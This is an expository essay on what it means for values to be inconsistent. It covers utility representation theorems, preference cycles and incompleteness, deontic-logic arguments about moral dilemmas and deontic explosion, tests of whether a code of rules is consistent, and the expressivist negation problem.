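# Whether an agent's values can be inconsistent, and how to check a utility function for contradictions

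## What does it mean to call values inconsistent?

People often say that someone's values contradict each other. For example, a voter may want both lower taxes and better hospitals, or a doctor may think that patients should always hear the truth and also that nobody should frighten the dying. Economists and decision theorists describe what someone values with a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome one number, higher for the outcomes the person ranks higher. Values described this way seem unable to contradict each other, since the numbers rank all the outcomes from lowest to highest. Both ways of talking can be right, because "inconsistent" can mean several different things.

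An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. An ought-judgement is a judgement about what someone should or should not do, or how things should or should not be. A preference is an agent's ranking of one option above another. The preference is strict if the two options are not tied, and an agent who considers them tied is indifferent between them.

There is less agreement about what a preference is. Some economists treat it as only a disposition to choose one thing over another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists instead take it to be a kind of judgement that explains the choice. Much of the disagreement about inconsistent values comes from this difference.

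### From preferences to numbers

A utility function represents an agent's preferences when it gives A at least as high a number as B exactly when the agent finds A at least as good as B. For a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or finds them equally good. They are transitive if, whenever the agent finds A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, it also finds A at least as good as C.

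In *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization*, the economist Dean proves this by assigning numbers to the options one at a time. A new option that ties with an earlier one gets the same number. One that ranks above all the earlier options gets the highest number plus one, and one that ranks below them all gets the lowest number minus one. Any other option gets the number halfway between those of the nearest option above it and the nearest below. Completeness ensures that the new option can be compared with every earlier one, and transitivity ensures that the options above it outrank those below it.

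These numbers represent only the order of someone's preferences. If someone prefers Jaffa Cakes to Kit Kats and Kit Kats to crisps, the utilities 3, 2 and 1 fit those preferences, and Dean's example of 100,000, −1 and −2 fits them equally well. It would be pointless to ask whether this person likes Kit Kats twice as much as crisps.

Decision theorists use lotteries to measure how far apart the options are. A lottery is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. The traveller is offered either a certain trip to Bangkok or a lottery between the other two cities, and the odds are varied. If the traveller is indifferent when the lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok is at 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff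 is 1.

That calculation assumes that the traveller values a lottery at its expected utility, meaning the utility of each prize times its probability, added up. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences allow this assumption. There are four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: the comparisons chain together, as above.
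- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent mixes A and B, in the same proportion, with the same third prospect, the ranking of the two mixtures matches the ranking of A and B. Someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok also prefers a coin flip between Cardiff and staying at home to a coin flip between Bangkok and staying at home.

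The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem states that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for its scale and zero point, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit differ only in the size of a degree and where zero falls. We could instead put Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, and Bangkok would then have to be 4. The ratio between gaps stays fixed, so on either scale the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. The function also can't be used to compare people, since two travellers with identical preferences may differ enormously in how much the outcomes matter to them.

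The theorem is mathematical, so it doesn't establish whether anyone satisfies the axioms or ought to. Continuity shows how hard this can be to judge. Many people think no probability of death, however small, is worth accepting for a chance at ten dollars. But the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that these people would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill they had dropped, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

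### Judgements, choices and functions

"Inconsistent" might describe a set of judgements, a pattern of choices or a utility function.

A set of judgements is inconsistent when they cannot all hold together. The test for preferences is fairly simple, since they are inconsistent if no ranking fits them all. Ought-judgements are harder to test, partly because philosophers disagree about whether there are real moral dilemmas, in which an agent ought to do each of two things and can do either but not both.

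A pattern of choices is inconsistent when no utility function rationalises it, that is, when the agent cannot have been picking the highest-scoring option every time. Dean gives the smallest case. Offered x or y, someone takes x; offered y or z, they take y; offered x or z, they take z. This person need not have stated any values at all. There is a catch, though. If the choices show only that the agent took *one of* the best options available, then a function that gives x, y and z the same number fits them, and would fit any other choices too. The pattern becomes inconsistent only once there is reason to think that at least one of the three choices reflects a strict preference. (One common reason for calling such a pattern a defect is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves the agent with a sure loss.)

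A utility function cannot be inconsistent, because it assigns exactly one number to each outcome. A rule that assigned two different numbers to the same outcome would not be a function. For any two outcomes, either one has a higher number or the two numbers are equal.

A description of a utility function can be contradictory, although the function itself cannot. A specification is a set of statements meant to pick out a utility function, and it is contradictory if no function satisfies all of them. Similarly, the phrase "a number greater than five and less than three" is contradictory because no number fits it.

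Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) has a standard example, a diner who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Write A for onions, B for pineapple and C for mushrooms. A utility function for this diner would have to satisfy three inequalities:

1. u(A) > u(B)
2. u(B) > u(C)
3. u(C) > u(A)

Together, (1) and (2) imply that u(A) > u(C). This and (3) imply that u(A) > u(A). No number is greater than itself, so no utility function can satisfy all three. The derivation uses only the order of the numbers, so choosing different numbers can't avoid the contradiction.

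A chain of preferences that returns to its start like this is called a cycle. The contradiction comes from all three preferences together, since any two of them fit an ordinary ranking. Without (3), for instance, the toppings could have utilities 3, 2 and 1. If the diner found each topping only *at least as good* as the next, equal utilities for all three would satisfy every preference. But if even one preference in the cycle is strict, no utilities can satisfy them all.

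The argument does not show which preference the diner should give up. Three toppings can be strictly ranked in six ways, all of them consistent.

### Goals that nothing can satisfy

A contradictory specification is easy to confuse with a goal that nobody can achieve. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on whether an intelligent agent could pursue any goal, includes the goal of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, which it calls self-contradictory. That description of the table does contradict itself, but the goal can be written as a consistent utility function that gives an outcome 1 if the number of apples is both even and odd, and 0 otherwise. Every possible outcome then gets 0, so the function is constant. It satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, since an agent who is indifferent between all lotteries has complete, transitive preferences and violates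 none of the other axioms. But it gives the agent no guidance, because every action, such as eating the apples or counting them, scores the same.

No function meets the description in the pizza topping example. The apple example does have such a function, but no outcome scores higher than all the others.

Splitting the goal into two does not help much. Suppose an outcome earns one point if the number of apples is even and one point if it is odd. Every outcome then scores 1, so the function is constant again. The agent has a reason to act only if the rewards are unequal. If even earns two points and odd earns one, for example, the agent makes the number even, and the two aims are just competing considerations with different weights in a single function.

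Arbital contrasts the apples with the merely intractable goal of making a certain cryptographic hash of the state of the universe equal zero as often as possible. A hash is a scrambled digest of some data, and in practice nobody can steer it towards a chosen value. Some outcomes may well score higher than others on this goal, but no one could work out how to reach them, even for a large reward. This limits what the agent can achieve but has no bearing on whether its goal is consistent.

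### Gaps and trade-offs

Preferences can also fail to fit a utility function because they are incomplete, meaning that the agent neither prefers one of two options nor considers them equally good. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that an agent may reasonably be unable to say whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty. *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local* (Mandler, 2025) explains that such gaps can arise when a person thinks several utility functions are reasonable ways to decide, but the functions rank a pair of options differently and no overall ranking of the pair follows.

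A gap, where two options are unranked, is different from a tie. Mandler (2025) counts two options as tied when every option better than one is also better than the other, and every option worse than one is also worse than the other. Suppose someone has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, but prefers mint with chocolate chips to plain mint. If pistachio and mint were tied, this person would also have to prefer mint with chocolate chips to pistachio. Many people would say they don't, and for them pistachio and mint are unranked.

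Some writers count incompleteness as a form of inconsistency. *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones* calls preferences inconsistent if they violate any of the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, one of which is completeness. This is convenient for mathematics, but it groups the person who cannot rank literacy against old age with the diner whose preferences form a cycle. The first person has no conflicting preferences and could fill the gap either way without giving any up, whereas the diner must give something up to get a utility function. Most decision theorists seem to draw this distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many do not think rationality requires complete preferences, only that the preferences could be completed without violating the other requirements, especially transitivity. Often the gaps do not need to be filled. The encyclopedia's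 entry on preferences gives the example of someone choosing among five objects who knows which is best and so does not need to rank the other four.

In a trade-off, an agent values two things, but more of one means less of the other. A voter who wants lower taxes and better hospitals faces a trade-off. These values are consistent, because a utility function can give weight to both and specify how much of one is worth how much of the other.

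*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes a hospital administrator who has $100 million to spend and wants to save as many lives as possible. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three lives. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one. Training nurses in hygiene costs $10,000 and saves an expected hundred lives. An administrator who buys whatever saves a life for less than $500,000 will pay for the machine and the training and refuse the transplant. These decisions are consistent, even though the refusal may feel terrible, because all three apply the same maximum price per life.

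Inconsistency arises when an agent's exchange rate between goods shifts from one trade to the next. In the same essay, Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends with five apples and one orange, three apples fewer than she started with. If she made each trade willingly, she found each new holding at least as good as the one before. Together, the trades imply that she finds five apples and an orange at least as good as eight apples and an orange. But if she likes apples at all, she must strictly prefer the eight apples and an orange. Her preferences form a cycle, as in the pizza example, but valuing two kinds of fruit did not cause it.

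### Preferences or only statements of them?

Participants in a long exchange on a web forum about rationality disagreed over whether preferences themselves can be inconsistent. One argued that only *stated* preferences can be. On this view, a preference is a ranking of possible futures, and a ranking cannot loop back on itself because an outcome cannot be both strictly better and strictly worse than another. The participant described inner conflict as a weighted sum with some terms for and some against, plus a large remainder that people have avoided thinking about. Someone might say that killing is never acceptable and then, when asked about self-defence, allow an exception. The participant thought that the preference in such a case had been the same all along and only the statement of it had improved, and that enough reflection leads to a single consistent set of preferences.

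An opponent replied that the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem only links the axioms to a utility function, and that people are known to violate them. The opponent accepted transitivity as a requirement of reason but saw good reasons to reject the other three, and reported having preferences that violate independence and continuity even after years of reflection. If someone answers that these are not the opponent's *real* preferences, or that more reflection would remove them, it is hard to see what could count as a counterexample. Another participant objected that the argument assumes preferences are well defined, and someone who cannot make up their mind may not have well-defined ones.

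Part of this dispute is about what "preference" means. If it means a place in a ranking that a utility function already represents, then preferences are consistent by definition, and calling them consistent gives us no information about people. If it means a comparative judgement or a disposition to choose, then the definition allows cycles. A person can judge A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, just as they can hold three beliefs that cannot all be true.

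But the first participant also claimed that behind a person's conflicting statements there is a consistent ranking that reflection would uncover. No definition can settle that. It may be true for some people and some questions, and the self-defence case is a plausible example. The general claim needs evidence, and evidence can count for or against it only if somebody says in advance how much reflection is enough.

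## Can two ought-judgements contradict each other?

Preferences are inconsistent when no ranking fits them all. Ought-judgements come without a ranking, so philosophers test them with deontic logic, the logic of what is obligatory, permissible and forbidden. In its notation, OA means that the agent ought to do A, where A is an act such as meeting Jones. The symbol ¬ means "not", and its position changes the meaning. O¬A means that the agent ought *not* to do A, so meeting Jones would be wrong. ¬OA means only that the agent has no obligation to do A, so meeting Jones may be fine.

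Two statements are contradictories if exactly one of them must be true. The contradictory of OA is ¬OA. "I ought to meet Jones" and "I ought not to meet Jones" have the forms OA and O¬A, so they are not a formal contradiction. Promises work the same way. Nobody can both have made and not have made a particular promise, but a careless person can promise Jones a meeting and then promise Smith that it won't happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* gives a similar pair of promises as an example. The person seems to have two conflicting obligations, but the situation hardly looks logically incoherent.

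Deriving a contradiction from OA and O¬A requires further principles. Philosophers have debated these principles for some sixty years, mostly by debating whether moral dilemmas exist.

### Conflicts and dilemmas

The logician Lou Goble gives an example in his chapter of the *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (ed. Gabbay, Horty et al., 2013). Ada has promised to take her son to the circus on Friday afternoon, but she also ought to attend an important meeting of her committee that afternoon. She can do either but not both.

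The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* counts a conflict like this as a genuine dilemma only if neither requirement outweighs the other. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates discusses whether to return a borrowed weapon to a friend who is no longer in his right mind. Most people think that protecting others from harm clearly matters more here than returning what you borrowed, which would mean this isn't a genuine dilemma. A better candidate is the conflict faced by Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who wanted to join the forces fighting Nazi Germany but was his mother's one consolation.

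The philosopher W. D. Ross distinguished *prima facie* duties from what an agent ought to do all things considered. A prima facie duty is a real claim on the agent, but other duties can outweigh it. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial reason, and then comes across the victims of a serious accident, has a prima facie duty to keep the promise and a weightier one to help, so all things considered this person should help. Everyone agrees that prima facie duties can conflict, so the dispute is about whether two all-things-considered oughts ever conflict.

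Other conflicts seem to disappear when we distinguish two senses of "ought". The law may require what conscience forbids, but "legally ought" does not contradict "morally ought". However, people also combine the two senses when they reason. In an example from the philosopher John Horty, the law requires Smith to fight in the army or do alternative national service, and Smith's conscience forbids fighting. It seems to follow that Smith ought to do the alternative service. As Goble points out, neither the law alone nor conscience alone requires this. The conclusion needs an "ought" that covers both, and under that "ought" the law and conscience can conflict again.

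### Two ways to derive a contradiction

Suppose that neither of Ada's obligations outweighs the other. Write A for taking her son to the circus and B for going to the meeting. There are two standard ways to derive a contradiction from her situation. (Both treat ought-judgements as true or false, which some philosophers deny.)

The argument from inheritance uses two principles:

- Deontic consistency: if A is obligatory, then not doing A is not obligatory. In symbols, OA → ¬O¬A.
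- Inheritance: if doing A necessarily brings about B, and A is obligatory, then B is obligatory too. In symbols, □(A → B) → (OA → OB), where □ means "necessarily".

It then runs as follows:

1. OA. (Ada ought to go to the circus.)
2. OB. (Ada ought to go to the meeting.)
3. Ada cannot do both A and B.
4. Necessarily, if Ada does B, she does not do A. (From 3.)
5. O¬A. (From 2 and 4, by inheritance.)
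6. ¬O¬A. (From 1, by deontic consistency.)

Line 6 is the negation of line 5, so this is a contradiction in the strict sense. The argument only covers conflicts between two obligations. Goble notes that if Ada had three obligations and could meet any two but not all three, the proof would also need the principle of agglomeration.

Agglomeration is the principle that if you ought to do A and ought to do B, you ought to do both. In symbols, (OA and OB) → O(A and B). The argument from agglomeration combines it with the principle that "ought" implies "can", which means that people are only ever obliged to do what they are able to do. The first three lines are the same as before:

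1. OA.
2. OB.
3. Ada cannot do both A and B.
4. O(A and B). (From 1 and 2, by agglomeration.)
5. ¬O(A and B). (From 3, because "ought" implies "can".)

Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other. Like the cycle in the diner's pizza preferences, the proof shows that something must be given up, but not what. Someone who sincerely holds that Ada ought to do each thing contradicts themselves only if they also accept the principles used in the proof.

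### Which premise should go?

Some philosophers, including Earl Conee and Michael Zimmerman, respond by denying that there are dilemmas. They argue that the principles are conceptual truths, meaning that the principles follow from what obligation is. Most of the debate has been about agglomeration, but David Brink stresses the argument from inheritance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, opponents of dilemmas would do better to follow Brink, because the principles behind inheritance have a stronger claim to be conceptual truths.

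Deontic consistency is especially hard to give up. McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, shows that it follows from two simpler principles: if an act is obligatory then it is permissible, and an act is permissible if and only if it is not obligatory to refrain from it. Anyone who rejects deontic consistency therefore has to reject one of these principles. Even E. J. Lemmon, who believed in dilemmas, thought that a deontic logic without deontic consistency would contain only truisms and paradoxes.

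Supporters of dilemmas therefore often reject inheritance instead, and there are reasons to doubt it unrelated to dilemmas. Risto Hilpinen and Paul McNamara, in their historical chapter of the same handbook, trace one to the medieval theologian Stephen Langton. If a man visits his sick father, then necessarily his father is sick. But the man ought to visit his sick father, and it doesn't follow that his father ought to be sick. This is less damaging to the argument about Ada than it first appears, because going to the meeting keeps Ada away from the circus, whereas the visit doesn't make the father sick.

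A case from James Forrester is more troublesome. Suppose John Doe is going to kill his mother, and that if he kills her, he ought to do it gently. It seems to follow that he ought to kill her gently. But killing her gently involves killing her, so by inheritance he ought to kill her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to avoid this conclusion. We can give up inheritance, or we can deny that "he ought to kill her gently" follows from "if he kills her, he ought to do it gently" and the fact that he kills her. Because the second option is available, the case doesn't refute inheritance by itself.

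Lemmon responded to the argument from agglomeration by giving up the principle that "ought" implies "can", taking dilemmas as the counterexample. An opponent can just as easily take the principle as proof that there are no dilemmas, so the result is a standoff unless there is an independent reason to doubt the principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has gone furthest in looking for such reasons.

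Bernard Williams and Bas van Fraassen kept "ought implies can" and rejected agglomeration. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, sets out Williams's reasoning. People who know they are in a conflict think that they ought to do *each* of the two things, but not that they ought to do *both*. This matches their abilities, since they can do either one but not both.

Williams also thought that moral conflicts come from the world and not from logic. In the Greek legend, Agamemnon is told that he must sacrifice his daughter so that his fleet can sail for Troy. Williams says that as a commander Agamemnon ought to further the expedition, and as a father he ought not to kill his daughter. These duties conflict only because a goddess is holding up the ships, which makes it look as if he both ought and ought not to kill her (OA and O¬A). Williams set aside principles that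 nobody could satisfy together in any conceivable world, such as those of a man who thinks he ought to avoid all blood sports and also ought to go foxhunting.

But rejecting agglomeration blocks the ordinary proof of the harmless conclusion that Smith ought to do alternative service. Let F stand for fighting in the army and S for alternative service. The proof goes from O(F or S) and O¬F to O((F or S) and ¬F) by agglomeration, and then to OS by inheritance. Beirlaen proposes keeping agglomeration only where the agent can do both things. On this proposal, someone who has promised to be at the gym at seven and at the airport at ten ought to do both. Someone who has promised to be at both places at seven ought to do each, but it doesn't follow that they ought to do both.

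Neither Williams's answer nor Lemmon's is enough to show that dilemmas are possible. The argument from inheritance uses neither agglomeration nor "ought implies can", so Williams and Lemmon still have to give up inheritance or deontic consistency. John Holbo goes further and proposes that all these principles hold only in ideal worlds. In our world they would serve as advice to look for a permissible option, which may not exist.

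### Guilt, and Sophie's choice

Williams and Ruth Barcan Marcus also used the way people feel after choosing to argue that dilemmas exist. It would be appropriate for Sartre's student to feel remorse whether he left his mother or stayed. If remorse is appropriate only for someone who has done wrong, he does wrong either way.

McConnell replies that the student's feeling might be regret. Regret is appropriate whenever something bad happens, even if nobody is to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an army medic who must amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic. She will intensely regret the pain, but she has not done wrong. Insisting that the student should feel remorse instead assumes that he has done wrong, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. The strength of his feeling doesn't show that it is remorse, because regret can be just as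 intense. The argument therefore gives people who already believe in dilemmas a way to explain the student's feelings, but it shouldn't persuade anyone else that dilemmas exist.

Hard cases don't prove that there are dilemmas either. Even if people who deny dilemmas can't say what Sartre's student should do, one of his obligations may still be stronger than the other. McConnell points out that historians and physicists often can't tell which of two hypotheses is correct, and we don't conclude that neither is.

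This reply is harder to make when the two obligations come from the same rule. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi concentration camp tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will live and which will die. If she refuses, both will die. She has the same reason to save each child, so neither obligation outweighs the other.

Zimmerman and others answer that Sophie has a disjunctive obligation, which is to save one child or the other. If C is saving the first child and D is saving the second, then O(C or D) is true but OC and OD are both false. We already think this way about less terrible cases. Someone who can afford to help only one of several good charities ought to give to one of them, and few people would say that every choice is a moral failure. The disjunctive obligation also explains why the agent can't walk away. Goble considers someone who can rescue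 either of two twins but not both. If the rescuer had no obligation to save the first, none to save the second, and no disjunctive obligation, they would be free to save neither.

The reply works less well if we describe Sophie's situation by what she must *not* do. Choosing a child to die seems forbidden, and so does letting both die, so every option seems forbidden. Philosophers call this a prohibition dilemma. "You ought to do one of these" is a natural answer to a donor with a list of good charities, but it is less convincing to someone whose options all seem wrong. An opponent of dilemmas has to say that choosing a child is not wrong for Sophie, because refusing is worse. This position is coherent, but it is a moral claim about her case and doesn't follow from logic.

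### How one conflict can make everything obligatory

Someone who believes in dilemmas might try to drop deontic consistency and keep everything else, so that OA and O¬A can both be true. But then a single conflict makes every act obligatory. Logicians call this deontic explosion, and Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012), in *Tolerating Deontic Conflicts by Adaptively Restricting Inheritance*, show how it happens:

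1. OA and O¬A. (The conflict.)
2. O(A and ¬A). (From 1, by agglomeration.)
3. "A and ¬A" implies B, whatever B is.
4. OB. (From 2 and 3, by inheritance.)

Line 3 is a rule of classical logic. One statement implies another if the first can't be true while the other is false. "A and ¬A" can't be true, so it implies every statement. If Ada ought to go to the circus and ought not to go, it follows that she ought to burn down the circus tent and also that she ought not to.

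Standard deontic logic, the most studied system, contains deontic consistency as well as agglomeration and inheritance, so a conflict is already a contradiction in it, and anything follows. *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (2024) stresses that removing deontic consistency is not enough, since the four lines above don't use it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic*, the remaining principles also make having two conflicting obligations equivalent to having a single obligation to do something logically impossible. These seem different, since Ada could carry out each of her obligations.

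Restricting agglomeration to acts that can be done together, as Beirlaen suggests, stops the argument at line 2. But another argument, which van der Torre and Tan analyse as van Fraassen's paradox, reaches the same conclusion from OA and O¬A. Going to the circus implies "going to the circus or burning down the tent", so by inheritance Ada ought to do one or the other. She also ought not to go to the circus. She could meet both obligations by burning down the tent from outside, so the restricted principle allows us to combine them, and it follows that she ought to burn down the tent.

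The argument about Ada follows the same pattern as the one about Smith. Smith's "fight or serve" came from the law, while Ada's "circus or arson" came from one of the two conflicting judgements, but a rule that depends only on whether two acts are compatible applies to both cases in the same way. Logicians have built several systems that allow conflicts by restricting one or more of the principles, but it is difficult to block the argument about Ada without also blocking the one about Smith.

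### When is a whole code consistent?

So far the question has been whether two judgements can both be true. Someone who writes rules needs to know whether a whole code is consistent, and there are at least three definitions of consistency for a code.

*Quandaries and the Logic of Rules* (Hamblin, 1972) describes a soldier who promises to meet his girlfriend at six. His commanding officer then recalls him to his unit by five. Suppose the soldier's code has only two rules, "keep your promises" and "obey lawful orders", and neither takes priority. Whatever he does now, he will break one of them.

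His code is consistent by Marcus's definition. She counts a set of rules as consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in every circumstance that arises. A world in which orders never interfere with promises is possible, so the code meets this condition. McConnell (1988) notes in *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts* that the definition mirrors the usual one for sentences, which are consistent if they could all be true together. Marcus could therefore accept dilemmas without accepting that morality is inconsistent.

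McConnell agrees that such a code is consistent but doubts that this helps anybody who has to follow it. A defence lawyer has a duty to keep a client's secrets and to be candid with the court, which includes reporting the client's perjury. The lawyer could easily fulfil both duties in a world where clients never commit perjury, but knowing this doesn't help a lawyer whose client has committed it.

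Marcus's test may be even weaker than that. Hamblin imagines a parking lot with two signs, one requiring drivers to leave their keys in the dash and the other requiring them to remove the ignition key. No driver who parks there can obey both. But in a world where nobody parks there, nobody disobeys either sign, so the signs seem to pass the test if we read it literally. To avoid this, we could consider only worlds in which the rules apply to someone.

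According to Payette's *Normative Inconsistency* (2017), the logician Georg Henrik von Wright held that a rational rule-maker must intend the rules to be followable. To test a set of obligations, we write down what each one requires and check whether all the requirements could be met together. The soldier's two general rules pass, because people could keep every promise and obey every order. But once he has made the promise and received the order, his particular obligations, to meet his girlfriend at six and not to meet her at six, fail the test. The result therefore depends on whether we test the general rules or the particular obligations they produce.

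Von Wright added the condition that each permitted act must be compatible with everything obligatory. We check the permissions one at a time, because people don't have to use all of them. A rule-maker can sensibly permit you to stay and also permit you to leave, but it makes no sense to require you to stay and permit you to leave. Hamblin gives the example of a pass that entitles its holder to go anywhere in the precincts and also forbids entry to security areas. If the security areas are part of the precincts, the pass fails von Wright's test.

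Hamblin agreed that the pass is inconsistent but saw that it causes no practical trouble, since a holder who stays out of the security areas breaks no rule. He was interested in quandaries, situations in which someone cannot act without breaking a rule, where doing nothing counts as acting. Permissions never create a quandary because they don't require anything, so we can remove them before looking for one.

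Whether a code leads to quandaries depends on what people do, and Hamblin graded codes by how easily people can avoid them. From strongest to weakest, the grades are:

- Absolute: no quandary can arise, even if people break the rules. "Keep any promise that is not incompatible with an earlier one" meets this standard, as long as nobody can make two promises at the same moment.
- Legislative: no quandary can arise if everybody obeys the rules. The rules of bridge are presumably like this. A player who plays two cards on one trick will later have to play a card and have none left, but only because of the earlier violation.
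- Strategic: everyone has a lawful way of acting that will keep them out of quandaries, whatever the others lawfully do.
- Minimal: it is possible for everyone to act so that no quandary arises, though this may take cooperation.

The soldier's code is not legislatively free of quandaries, because neither the promise nor the recall broke a rule. It is strategically free of them, provided that the officer's orders never conflict with each other, because the soldier could have avoided the problem by making no promises. Hamblin imagines a court martial using this reasoning to tell the soldier that he had no right to make the promise when he knew he might be recalled. But Hamblin thought that if the risk of a quandary is small enough, it may be reasonable to take it and accept the consequences.

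Suppose the code instead has a single rule, "obey every order from either of two officers". One officer orders the soldier to stay at the gate and the other orders him to leave. This code passes Marcus's test, since there is a possible world in which the officers never disagree. But it fails Hamblin's strategic test, because the soldier cannot prevent the officers from giving these orders. It reaches only the minimal grade, which is close to Marcus's definition because both require just one possible course of events in which everybody complies.

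A code can also give two people obligations that can't both be met, even when neither person's own obligations conflict. In an example from McConnell, Sally and Frank have each promised their daughter a certain doll, and the only shop in town that sells it has one left. Each ought to buy it and each can, but they can't both succeed. McConnell argues that reasoning from agglomeration doesn't extend to such cases, because agglomeration and "ought implies can" are about what a single agent ought to do, and no single agent can choose an act that Sally and Frank would have to perform together. Conflicts of this kind can still arise under some theories that people praise for ruling out dilemmas, such as act utilitarianism, under which each person ought to do whatever has the best consequences.

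The three definitions of a consistent code capture different meanings of "contradiction". A code that fails Marcus's test is like a contradictory specification of a utility function, because nothing could satisfy all of it. Von Wright's test detects contradictions in what a rule-maker wants from people, including a permission that conflicts with the same rule-maker's prohibitions. Hamblin's test detects traps, which may depend on a promise, an order or some other event that the rules do not mention. Two judgements of the form OA and O¬A, about the same act at the same time, immediately fail von Wright's test. Payette calls such a pair normatively inconsistent but logically consistent.

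## Why should judgements that are neither true nor false have to agree?

The proofs about Ada assumed that ought-judgements are true or false. If they are, the problem with contradicting yourself is that at least one of your beliefs must be false, as when someone believes both that the committee meets on Friday and that it doesn't. But many philosophers think that ought-judgements are more like commands or feelings than beliefs. The commands "shut the door" and "don't shut the door" conflict, but neither is false.

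David Hume raised a similar difficulty for preferences in the eighteenth century. As Allan Gibbard recalls in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other* (2007), Hume held that "reason is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions". By passions he meant desires and emotions. Hume thought that a desire, unlike a belief, does not represent anything and so cannot be false. At most, it can depend on a false belief, as when someone wants a fruit because they wrongly expect it to taste good. He concluded that someone who would rather let the whole world be destroyed than get a scratch on their finger is not violating reason.

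That example involves a single preference, so it doesn't settle whether several preferences can clash. But Hume's argument makes it harder to say what would be wrong if they did. The diner whose pizza preferences form a cycle may have no false beliefs about pizza.

### Commands

Logicians usually call an inference valid if its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false. Commands are neither true nor false, so by this definition no command can be a premise or a conclusion. Yet people seem to draw such conclusions all the time. Hansen, in *Is there a Logic of Imperatives?*, gives an example along these lines:

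1. Open the door!
2. Nobody can open the door without unlocking it first.
3. Therefore: unlock the door!

In the 1930s the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen pointed out that the definition rules out inferences that seem obviously correct. Philosophers call this Jørgensen's dilemma.

Jørgensen endorsed a solution by Walter Dubislav. In this method, we describe the situation in which someone has obeyed a command ("the door is open"), draw an ordinary conclusion from the description ("someone has unlocked the door"), and turn that conclusion back into a command. The method assumes that for each command there is a descriptive sentence that is true if people satisfy the command and false if they violate it. Hansen calls this Weinberger's principle and says it is accepted even by writers who deny that reasoning with commands reduces to reasoning with descriptions.

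Dubislav's method has odd results. Suppose someone can support their aged parents only by robbing somebody. "Support your aged parents!" would then imply "Rob somebody!", which is probably not what the person giving the command wanted. Hansen concludes that there is no logic of commands. On his view, we reason instead about statements such as "according to his orders, the soldier must stay at the gate", which is true or false even though the order is neither.

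But such statements don't explain why orders conflict. When the two officers give the soldier opposite orders, the statements that one requires him to stay and the other requires him to leave are both true. The orders conflict because he can't do both. Weinberger's principle is enough to show this, since "the soldier stays" and "the soldier leaves" cannot both be true. We don't have to decide whether one command can imply another.

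### The negation problem

Expressivists hold that moral sentences express attitudes that are not beliefs. On a simple version of the view, "murder is wrong" expresses disapproval of murder, just as "grass is green" expresses the belief that grass is green. They try to explain why "murder is wrong" and "murder is not wrong" are inconsistent by showing that the attitudes the two sentences express conflict.

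Intentions are a promising model for such judgements. They are neither true nor false, but intending to go to the circus conflicts with intending not to go. Schroeder (2008), in *How Expressivists Can and Should Solve Their Problem with Negation*, calls an attitude inconsistency-transmitting if it is inconsistent to hold it towards inconsistent things. Belief and intention seem to have this feature, but wondering does not, since a person can consistently wonder both whether it will rain and whether it will stay dry.

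If disapproval works like intention, then disapproving of murder conflicts with disapproving of *not* murdering. But as Nicholas Unwin pointed out in 1999, expressivists need to explain a different conflict. The word "not" can go in three places in "Jon thinks that murder is wrong":

| What Jon thinks | In terms of disapproval |
|---|---|
| Jon thinks that murder is wrong. | Jon disapproves of murder. |
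| Jon does *not* think that murder is wrong. | Jon does not disapprove of murder. |
| Jon thinks that murder is *not* wrong. | ? |
| Jon thinks that *not* murdering is wrong. | Jon disapproves of not murdering. |

These are three different states of mind. In the second row, Jon may have no opinion. In the third, he thinks murder is permissible, and in the fourth, he thinks it is obligatory. "Jon disapproves of murder" has only two places for "not", so neither negation matches the third row.

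Could the missing attitude be disapproval of something else? Schroeder proves that it could not. Take an act that most people consider optional, such as whistling:

1. "Whistling is wrong" expresses disapproval of whistling.
2. "Whistling is not wrong" expresses disapproval of some act x.
3. "Not whistling is wrong" expresses disapproval of not whistling.
4. "Not whistling is not wrong" expresses disapproval of some act y.

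Sentences 1 and 2 are inconsistent, so x must be something nobody can do while whistling. Sentences 3 and 4 are also inconsistent, so y must be something nobody can do without whistling. So nobody can do both x and y, which would make 2 and 4 inconsistent. But 2 and 4 are consistent, and together they mean that whistling is optional.

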